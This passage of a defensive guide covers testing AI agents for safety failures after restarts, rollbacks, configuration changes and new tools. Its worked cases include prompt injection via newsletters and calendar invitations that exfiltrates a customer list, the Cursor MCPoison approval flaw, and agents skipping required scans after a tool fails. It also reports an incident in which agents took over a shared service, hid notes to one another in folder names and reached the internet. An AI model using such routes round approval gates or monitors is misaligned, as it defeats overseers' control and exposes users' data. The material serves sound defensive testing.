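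Products differ in what they save, which is part of the difficulty. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save workflow progress. The agents Hermes and Cline mainly save project files, while E2B saves the files and running programs of an entire isolated machine. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of the five and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint each time. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, some relevant part of the agent's own state did not match the restored checkpoint. This never happened with E2B, though E2B cannot restore anything outside that machine either.

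The researchers counted any mismatch that could change the result of the task, so that percentage is not a rate of exploitable flaws. But when they sampled 30 of the failures and built an attack on each, using malicious instructions that the agent loaded as part of its task, all 30 attacks worked.

One of their longer examples resembles the office assistant case. A user lets Cline test a forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox and later switches to the real mailbox for a harmless check. An outside service that the attacker controls then causes an error, and the user restores Cline's task history. Cline repeats the step that creates the rule, but the mail service is still on the real mailbox, so real emails go to the forwarding address. Each part of the system worked as designed, and a replay with only one mailbox would not have shown the problem.

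### Pausing is a weaker test than crashing

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found that testing recovery by pausing an agent for approval and then continuing can miss faults that appear when the process is killed. Khan tested released versions of five agent frameworks with scripted tasks and no language model, and counted external effects in a separate record. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat completed tasks when it resumed after pausing for a person, but when it resumed after Khan killed the process, it repeated a task whose result was already on disk, contrary to its documentation.

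Khan also returned to the same saved approval request in LangGraph twice, answering "yes" the first time and "no" the second. LangGraph stored the "no" but acted on the earlier "yes". For an approval gate, this is at least as worrying as a duplicate, because the employee would believe they had stopped the action.

An action approved once could also be carried out several times if several processes resumed the same paused run at once, which might happen if a company's recovery software starts more than one replacement. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing anything. In tests with the repair, one process went ahead and the database rejected the other claims.

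### Retrying when nobody knows what happened

Permission can lapse while the agent is down. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) describes a refund that goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. The person who started the refund loses the right to issue refunds before a replacement process takes over. The replacement has to check whether the refund happened and, separately, whether it may send another.

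They compared four recovery methods by testing each on 42 scripted sequences of events, which they call histories. The histories combine 14 kinds of interruption or change with three kinds of payment provider: those that ignore duplicate requests, those that can only look up earlier requests, and those that can do neither. The table gives the results.

| Method of recovery | Histories handled safely | Refunds completed correctly | Outcomes left unknown |
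|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new reference, relying on the old permission | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Check the permission, then send with a new reference | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same reference | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| Look for evidence of the first request and never resend | 42 | 21 | 6 |

In every row, the safe histories include 15 in which the application rightly refused to start the refund. Checking the permission stopped refunds once the permission had lapsed, but six permitted retries paid twice. Reusing the same reference failed when the provider did not ignore duplicates or no longer recognised an old reference.

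The last method did best partly because it could leave a case open. If a lookup finds no refund, the first request may still be on its way, so it is not safe to send another. The application kept the money reserved in those cases, and in a real company someone would have to contact the provider. A tester should count such a case as safe but unfinished.

The researchers used their own versions of the methods, not the default behaviour of any product. They ran all the histories on LangGraph and on Temporal, a system for long-running workflows, and got identical results, which is unsurprising because both used the same application code. They also wrote the refund provider and the scoring program, so an independent check would be valuable.

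Marla and Bhatnagar's rule is stricter than CapLease's in that it requires current permission for every repeated request. CapLease continues a payment that has reached "prepared", even if the employee withdraws approval afterwards. If the bank never received the first request, the second one makes a payment that the employee no longer wants. If recovery stops instead, the company may not know whether it has paid. For large payments, it is probably better to stop and look up the first request. The company should choose the rule before the test, so the tester knows which result counts as a failure.

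### Detours around a failed check

When a tool fails, an agent may recover without restarting by looking for another way to finish the task, and may leave out a safety step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the AutoDojo team) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may upload the report unscanned with another tool.

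The researchers ran seven models on twelve kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. When they made the protective tool fail, agents dropped a required protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When failures occurred at random points, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%). In 39 of those 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only the finished work would have passed them.

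In the baseline runs, which had no failures, agents still skipped a protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%). GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective tool, it had ignored the protection from the start. A company that saw only those 25 runs might blame the broken tool and work on making it more reliable.

ARGUS, the researchers' defence, attaches the requirement to the action's effect, so the agent cannot lose it by choosing another tool. It works in three stages:

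1. It keeps a list of what must be true before each sensitive action, with evidence tied to the current version of the file. If the file changes after the scan, the scan no longer counts.
2. It tries the agent's replacement plan on an isolated copy and rejects the plan if a required protection is missing.
3. It checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, whichever tool the agent uses.

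In a separate set of 864 runs, 97 losses of protection occurred without ARGUS's checks and none in the 576 runs with them. As in Santos-Grueiro's tests, the zero mainly shows that the checks were in the right place. Task completion rates are more informative. When the protective tool failed and the checks only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 25.7% of its tasks. When ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to recover safely, the model completed 63.6%. DeepSeek Flash's completion rate rose from 77.8% to 100%. Agents rarely used the plan-checking stage, so most of the improvement probably came from the explanations.

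The same study also tested permissions that changed between planning and action. In 112 scripted cases, a version that checked the current permission blocked every outdated action, while one that relied on the original permission blocked none. This supports Santos-Grueiro's argument for checking authority at the moment of the action, and that argument applies equally after a restart.

For the office assistant, the tester can make the attachment scanner fail three times and ask the assistant to send a file. The message should wait or go out only after an equivalent scan. If it goes out unscanned, the scanning requirement probably exists only in the assistant's instructions.

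### What the log has to keep

A list of tool calls can show two payments without showing that both came from one approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a log entry every time state moves between the agent's conversation, history, memory and environment. Restart tests need these parts of it:

- the approval's identifier, the action and its arguments, the time, and how many times the agent has carried out that approval;
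- identifiers for the saved files, conversation and memory that a recovery restored;
- the effects that had already happened outside the agent when it went back;
- the identifier of the model server's cache, if the provider reveals it.

The cache holds calculations from text the model has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a cache left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. A company that rents its model may be unable to see the cache. If so, it should record this and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt without relying on the server's saved state.

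The log and the counts of used approvals must be stored where the agent cannot change them and where a rollback does not replace them with older copies. If a rollback does replace them, it erases the evidence recorded since the checkpoint.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their log on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as reusing an approval after a rollback. The full log revealed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%. Neither log produced a false alarm. Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose faults that their extra entries were meant to expose. The automatic parts of the log typically take less than a tenth of a millisecond per entry, so a company has little reason to leave out the approval counts.

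### The restart test sequence

Most of the numbers above come from systems that researchers built for testing. CapLease, the refund study, ARGUS and the logging study used simulated or local services. Khan and Wu and colleagues tested released software, but in workflows they set up themselves. Zheng and colleagues used the real Claude Code with a simulated bank.

The Claude Code flaw is the clearest evidence from a deployed product. Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports of repeated or misplaced tool actions, including repeated emails and charges, from 12 agent frameworks and products. In another report, a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of HashiCorp Vault, which stores secrets. These reports show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often. A company needs to test its own installation, and the office assistant is again a suitable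 example.

For each test, the tester prepares two messages. One is the newsletter attack, which the person playing the employee refuses when the approval prompt appears. The other is a harmless message to the test mailbox, which that person approves once. The correct result is always zero copies of the customer list and one copy of the approved message.

1. **Before a restart.** Run both messages in one session and count what arrives. This confirms that the gate works under ordinary conditions.
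2. **After a clean restart.** Shut the assistant down normally and start it again with the same disk and memory. Wait before giving it any work, because a planted startup command needs no request. Then send the newsletter again.
3. **After a crash between approval and effect.** Kill the process after the employee has answered but before the harness sends anything, then let the assistant resume. Repeat the test with the crash just after the mail server accepts the approved message but before the harness records it.
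4. **From an old checkpoint.** Save a checkpoint just after the employee's answers, let the approved message go out, and restore the checkpoint. Then try a checkpoint from before the answers, and this time refuse the harmless message too. No further copy should arrive.

The tester rebuilds the copy between these tests, but not at the restart within a test. As before, the tester counts what reaches the receiving mailbox.

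Two copies of the approved message mean that the system allowed an approval to be reused or that the mail server does not ignore duplicates. If no copy arrives but the log lists the message as sent, recovery skipped the action. If no copy arrives and the assistant reports the message as unsent or its status as uncertain, the system has failed safely, although someone still has to finish the work. If the customer list arrives only after the restart, the tester should compare the settings, startup commands and memory with those from the first session.

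A test may also produce only one message because the agent never repeated the request. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents repeated the request in only 24% of runs after a restart or handover, so 20 crash tests might include about five in which the duplicate check had a repeated request to stop. Even if it stopped all five, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 45%. The tester can get better evidence by submitting the second request directly to the approval service, once with the original reference and once with a new one. In a baseline run with the duplicate check off, the same requests should produce a second message.

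## Controls that fail after a configuration change or a new tool

An AI office assistant that passes every restart test can still fail a month later, because administrators connect new tools and edit the rules, and the provider replaces the model. Any of these changes can make an old attack work again, even if the control that used to stop it is still switched on.

### An approval tied to a name

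Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability*. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. When the harness connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the model uses that list to choose which to call. Whoever controls the server therefore controls the code that runs and some of the text the model reads.

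Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reads a project's MCP servers from a configuration file, which developers often share with the rest of the project. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server on the developer's machine. Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name. Someone who could edit the shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project.

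The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison and reported it on July 16, 2025. It has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29 with release notes that did not mention the flaw, so Check Point retested the editor. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt.

A tester could have found this flaw without any malicious code.

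1. Add a server entry whose command leaves a harmless marker file, and approve it.
2. Reopen the project with nothing changed. The server should start without a prompt, which confirms that Cursor stored the approval.
3. Keep the entry's name, change the command so that it leaves a different marker, and reopen the project.
4. Look for the second marker before answering any prompt. If it is there, the old approval covered the new command.
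5. Refuse the new prompt, reopen the project, and check that the second marker is still missing.

The tester should repeat this with a change to only the command's arguments, and again with a change that comes from the shared project instead of a local edit. As with the Claude Code settings flaw, the tester would have found nothing wrong if the test had ended before the next start.

The fix leaves a gap that a company should test separately. An entry tells Cursor how to start a server, but the server's own code can change while the entry stays the same, for example if the command always fetches the latest version of a package. To check for this, the tester can leave the entry alone, change a tool description on a test server, and see whether anyone gets a warning. (The section on approval gates covers what an approval should bind to.)

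Asking after every change also means more prompts, and people refuse dangerous requests less often as they see more prompts. The prompt would be more useful if it showed the old and new commands side by side, so that users could tell an added space from a new program.

### A new tool and an unchanged rule

Suppose the company stopped the newsletter attack with a rule that `send_mail` accepts only company addresses, and the rule has passed its replays. The administrator then adds a calendar tool, `create_event`, that can invite anyone. The calendar service sends its own invitations, which never pass through `send_mail`. Hidden text in a newsletter could now get the assistant to put the customer list in a meeting description and invite the attacker. The invitation would send the list outside the company even though the mail rule still works.

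An exact replay could easily miss this. The recorded newsletter contains instructions to send an email, and the model may give up when `send_mail` rejects the call. The tester needs a variant that states the goal of getting the list to an outside address and lets the model choose the route. The tester should also send a `create_event` call with a made-up list directly to the calendar server, using the assistant's credentials and the test mailbox as the guest. If the invitation arrives, the route is open, whatever the model did in the full replay. This takes one call, so the company can do it for every new tool.

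A new tool can bring text in as well as send it out. If the assistant reads calendar invitations, a stranger can send the model instructions that bypass the company's mail filter. The Gemini flaw let an attacker use the calendar both to send instructions in and to get data out.

Other tools can undo controls in similar ways.

| New tool | Unchanged control | New way out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
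| Calendar | Ban on outside mail | The text of an invitation | Invite the test mailbox to a meeting with dummy data in the description |
| Document sharing | Ban on outside mail | A public link to the customer list | Share a dummy file and open the link from outside the company |
| Web browser | Approval gate on `send_mail` | Data added to a web address, as in ShadowLeak | Have the assistant open a page on a server that the tester owns |
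| Task scheduler | Monitor that follows one session | A message that goes out in tomorrow's session | Open a dummy list today and schedule its delivery |

Dehghantanha proposes a measure, privilege-escalation distance, that can flag such a tool before anyone runs an attack. The company draws its system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, the distance is the length of the shortest path from any member of U to any member of Π:

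PED = min dist(u, π), for u in U and π in Π

Suppose the only privileged action in the example is sending data outside, and mail was the only way to do it before the company added the calendar. With the mail rule in place, there is no path from the newsletter to an outside address. Adding the calendar creates a three-step path from the newsletter to the model, then to the calendar tool, and then to the outside guest. Dehghantanha treats the graph as fixed for each deployment, so the company has to redraw it whenever it adds a tool. The measure fails if the person drawing the graph doesn't know that the calendar sends invitations, which is another reason to make the direct call.

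To measure how much the calendar changes the attack's success rate, the tester can run the goal variant on four copies of the assistant, one for each combination of calendar present or absent and mail rule on or off. The tester can use the runs with the rule on to see whether the leak has reopened, and the runs with it off to see whether a longer tool list changes what the model attempts.

The list of available tools can also affect controls. Progent often granted the wrong permissions when it had many tools to choose from, and attack tools described like legitimate ones could get past it. It is therefore worth replaying the attack after a tool's description is reworded, even if its code is the same.

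### Repairs that break something else

When a company edits a rule to stop one attack, it also needs to know whether the edit has let another one in. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, define this kind of failure precisely. VEPA is a checker whose rules change during use. After a mistake, a language model proposes edits to the rules, and ordinary software rejects any edit that would make them invalid or contradictory. Let C be the set of past cases that the old policy decided correctly, each made up of an event e and the right answer y. If G_π(e) is the new policy's decision on e, the regressions are

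Reg(π) = {(e, y) ∈ C : G_π(e) ≠ y}

A regression is therefore a case that the old policy decided correctly and the new one does not. This includes cases that no rule covers any longer, because the new policy makes no decision on them. Wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing one both count, whether the new policy refuses a harmless message to a colleague or lets the customer list be sent out.

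VEPA allows some regressions. It scores each proposed policy from 0 to 1 on how well it repairs old failures and how well it preserves old successes, then picks the policy whose lower score is highest. Suppose one policy scores 0.90 for repair and 0.80 for preservation, and another scores 0.70 and 0.99. VEPA would choose the first, although it breaks more of what used to work. This compromise is reasonable for a general-purpose checker, but few companies would let a known attack steal customer data again to get better decisions elsewhere. A company could first rule out any policy that lets a recorded attack through, then use VEPA's method to choose among the rest.

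On a mixed stream of cases from three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong after VEPA's updates, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other methods that learn from feedback. If each of 12 recorded attacks independently had a 3.8% chance of succeeding again, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 37%. Even VEPA, which had the lowest rate of the five methods, therefore needs a replay after its updates.

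Replaying recorded cases against fixed rules takes very little time. Nguyen and colleagues report that checking an event against a rule with three conditions takes about a quarter of a millisecond. However, the rules read a fixed set of fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. A language model fills in these fields from the raw event and can get them wrong. If none of the fields can represent a calendar guest, editing the rules can't close the new route until someone extends the fields.

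VEPA also activates a new rule only when enough past cases support it. With the paper's settings, that takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, and about 32 if one does. A company that has lost its customer list once has only one supporting case, so it should write the rule by hand and activate it immediately.

A second study, *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that repairs often do damage elsewhere. In the study, an agent writes new instructions for itself after a failure, and software outside the agent decides which to keep. Where it can, the software replays up to three similar failures and up to two cases that used to go well. To be kept, an instruction must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in at least one of the failures, without lowering any score by that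 much in any replayed case.

Across 16 runs with four models, the software rejected 383 instructions after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a case that used to work. A tester who reran only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The number of damaging instructions may be higher, because each check covered at most two cases that had gone well. Tayebati and colleagues measured agents' task performance, so the 55% is not an estimate for security rules. But a security rule that blocks the attack in this week's newsletter can also let last year's attack through again, and only replaying last year's attack would reveal it.

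On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the software could not replay old cases, so it only checked whether the failure became less common over the next three sessions. It rejected no instructions in the four runs on that benchmark. An administrator who changes a rule and waits to see whether complaints stop relies on much the same check.

Instructions that are harmless individually can still conflict, so the software also replays all its stored cases with every current instruction active. It reports a failure if any score drops by 0.05 or more. Even this full replay can miss a gradual decline. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active instructions grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent's score went from 0.017 above an unmodified agent's to 0.016 below it, although every instruction had passed its own test.

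The full replay could not have caught this decline because it covered only cases where something had once gone wrong, checked for larger drops in single cases, and may not have reproduced how the agent searched its growing collection of instructions. For the office assistant, the company should also rerun ordinary tasks that have never caused trouble and track how many standing rules and memory notes the assistant has.

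### Releasing a policy change in stages

A new policy can pass every stored case and still block legitimate work that nobody thought to store. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber looks for such problems before a change reaches all its users. Their guardrail uses a language model to compare each user's request, and each final reply from the agent, with a list of permitted purposes. A change to that list goes through these stages:

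1. Someone copies the active policy and edits the copy, so the version in use stays the same.
2. The new version has to meet set thresholds on three collections of cases: clear-cut ones, attacks and difficult ones, and a sample of real traffic. Cases that prompted the change do not count towards the result.
3. An independent reviewer approves the release.
4. The new policy runs in shadow mode, which means that it judges a sample of live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Staff examine the cases where it disagrees with the active policy.
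5. The new policy takes effect for a limited part of the traffic and then for all of it. If a regression appears, Uber stops the release and keeps or restores the old version.

The same frozen copy goes through every stage after editing, so nobody can slip in a late change that the tests did not cover.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows less than 2% of interactions it should block. They do not give the number of cases behind these rates or compare staged releases with unstaged ones. The guardrail does not inspect tool calls, and they did not test it against indirect prompt injection. A company protecting the office assistant can copy the procedure but should not expect the same rates.

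Their benchmark results are a good reason to set thresholds for ordinary work as well as attacks. When the researchers added a list of forbidden purposes to the permitted ones, the guardrail approved 2.0% of bad messages, down from 4.7%, but blocked 8.2% of harmless ones, up from 3.6%. In a release test that used only attacks, this change would have looked like a clear improvement.

Shadow mode is better at finding legitimate work that a control would block than attacks it would miss, because a sample of ordinary traffic may contain no attacks. Like scoring old logs, it also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. The attack replays in the second stage are therefore still necessary.

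### When the model changes

Replacing the model behind a guardrail can weaken the guardrail even if its rules stay the same. Pal and colleagues tested five candidate models for Uber's guardrail on the same requests. The models approved 7% to 15% of general attack requests, so a change of model can double the number of attacks that get through. They also approved 49% to 100% of the most common harmless requests. Uber chose the model that approved the most requests of both kinds, because it blocked almost no legitimate work and was fast enough to check every message. Another company might reasonably choose differently.

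When the agent's own model changes, the tester has to repeat the baseline runs. If the new model ignores the newsletter even with the approval gate off, the old replay no longer tests the gate, so the tester needs a stronger attack or has to submit the recorded `send_mail` call directly. A defence that relies on the model following instructions needs a full retest, because Shah's added instruction worked almost perfectly for GPT-4o but poorly for Llama.

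In the July incident at OpenAI, both the model and the controls changed. Agents had taken over the software-package service that their test environments shared. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths, and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents found that they could leave notes for one another in folder names instead of in files. On July 9, one of them reached the internet by exploiting other parts of the same service.

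These agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained partly while the earlier message board and internet access were available. On July 7, OpenAI's mitigation might well have passed a replay of the June attack, since it blocked the route that attack used. But the service was still there, and the model had practice misusing it. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes regular automated security testing of its research infrastructure. Scheduled testing is useful here because some changes, such as what a model learned in training, do not appear in any configuration file.

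### Which change triggers which replay

A company cannot rerun every test after each small edit, but it can decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A sensible rule for the office assistant would be as follows.

| Change | Replays it triggers |
|---|---|
| Model, in the agent or in a checker | All recorded attacks, with new baseline runs, and the ordinary tasks |
| Harness or system prompt | Attacks that depend on instructions, memory or approval prompts, and the restart tests |
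| Tool added, removed or reworded | Every attack whose harm the tool could cause, stated as a goal, and one direct call for each new route |
| Policy, permissions or approval settings | Every recorded harmful call, sent directly to the control, and full runs wherever a model or a person makes the decision |
| Connected service, such as the mail server | Direct calls with the assistant's real credentials, and the test for duplicate messages |

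The rule works only if someone notices the change. Dehghantanha recommends that security test reports include the agent's version, a list of its tools, and hashes of its prompts and policies. The company can have the assistant's startup software write a similar record every time the assistant starts, and compare it with the record from the last successful retest. The record should contain:

- the versions of the model and harness;
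- hashes of the system prompt and of the policy that the checker has actually loaded, which may differ from the file someone edited;
- each tool's name, description, arguments and startup command;
- the permissions attached to the assistant's credentials, and the settings of the approval gate.

If the records differ, the assistant should start without the changed part, or not start at all, until the replays pass. Software outside the agent has to write and compare the records, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the agent could forge a match. To test this setup, the tester can change one word in a tool's description and restart the assistant, which should then not offer that tool.

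The record cannot show when a provider updates a model without changing its name, or when an outside company changes a tool's code but not its description. Because of these changes, the company needs to replay the attack on a schedule.

### The release gate

Dehghantanha suggests judging the replay results with an automatic release gate. The gate blocks a new version if the unsafe action rate, the share of test scenarios that lead to a forbidden action, rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. Checking each type separately is sensible because an improvement against one could otherwise hide a failure against another.

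Two points is a small margin for tests with random results. Dehghantanha gives 100 trials per type as an example. If the true rate of unsafe actions is 5% both before and after an update, the gate will still block the harmless update about one time in five, because the second set of trials will happen to include at least three more unsafe actions than the first. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the gate will miss the increase about one time in four. With 20 trials, one extra unsafe action raises the rate by five points, so the gate allows no increase.

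A gate that compares each version only with the one before would also let the rate rise two points at a time. The company should compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as the results from the last full retest. The gate needs no margin for attacks that a fixed rule is supposed to stop, and one success should block the release. The gate should also limit how many ordinary tasks the new version may fail.

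### What the replays cost

Suppose the company has 12 recorded attacks and makes five changes in a year, one of each kind. Running every attack 20 times after every change would take 12 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 runs, not counting baseline runs and ordinary tasks. The company can reduce this number by mapping which attacks each kind of change could affect and rerunning only those. The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

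| Change | Attacks affected | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 240 |
| Harness or system prompt | 6 | 120 |
| Tools | 5 | 100 |
| Policy or permissions | 4 | 80 |
| Connected services | 3 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 600 |

The map halves the work. If the policy contains only fixed rules, the company can also replace the 80 policy runs with 12 direct calls, one for each recorded attack, which leaves 520 full runs. This testing happens before release, so users don't wait for it. Tayebati and colleagues' system instead evaluates an agent after every turn while it works, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

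The tester can draw a first version of the map from the records of old runs, which show the tools and services that each attack used. Switching off one component at a time in the test copy will reveal others that the attack depended on. But neither method can link an old attack to a tool that did not exist at the time. On a map drawn this way, the newsletter attack depends on `send_mail` and the mail rule, so adding the calendar would not trigger a replay. For new tools, the tester has to select attacks by the harm they cause. The five attacks in the tools row might be the five that end with data leaving the company, whichever tool they originally used.

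The map can also be wrong about an existing component. Running each of the 30 skipped combinations twice helps catch such mistakes and adds only 60 runs. If one of those attacks now succeeds 60% of the time, two runs have an 84% chance of revealing it. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is only 19%, so this check finds large mistakes in the map but misses most small ones.

Two changes that are each safe alone, such as a new tool and a looser rule, might be dangerous together. Testing every pair of the five kinds of change would add 12 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 runs, twice as many as in the original plan. Testing only the exact combination that the company is about to release takes far fewer. A new model requires replaying all 12 attacks anyway, so a company that can choose when to adopt one should do it after the year's other changes. The same 240 runs will then test all the changes together.

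If an attack gets through after a release, restoring the previous version is usually the quickest remedy, but the rollback needs a replay too. The old policy passed its tests with the old set of tools. If an administrator restores last month's rules but leaves a newly added calendar tool connected, nobody has tested that combination.
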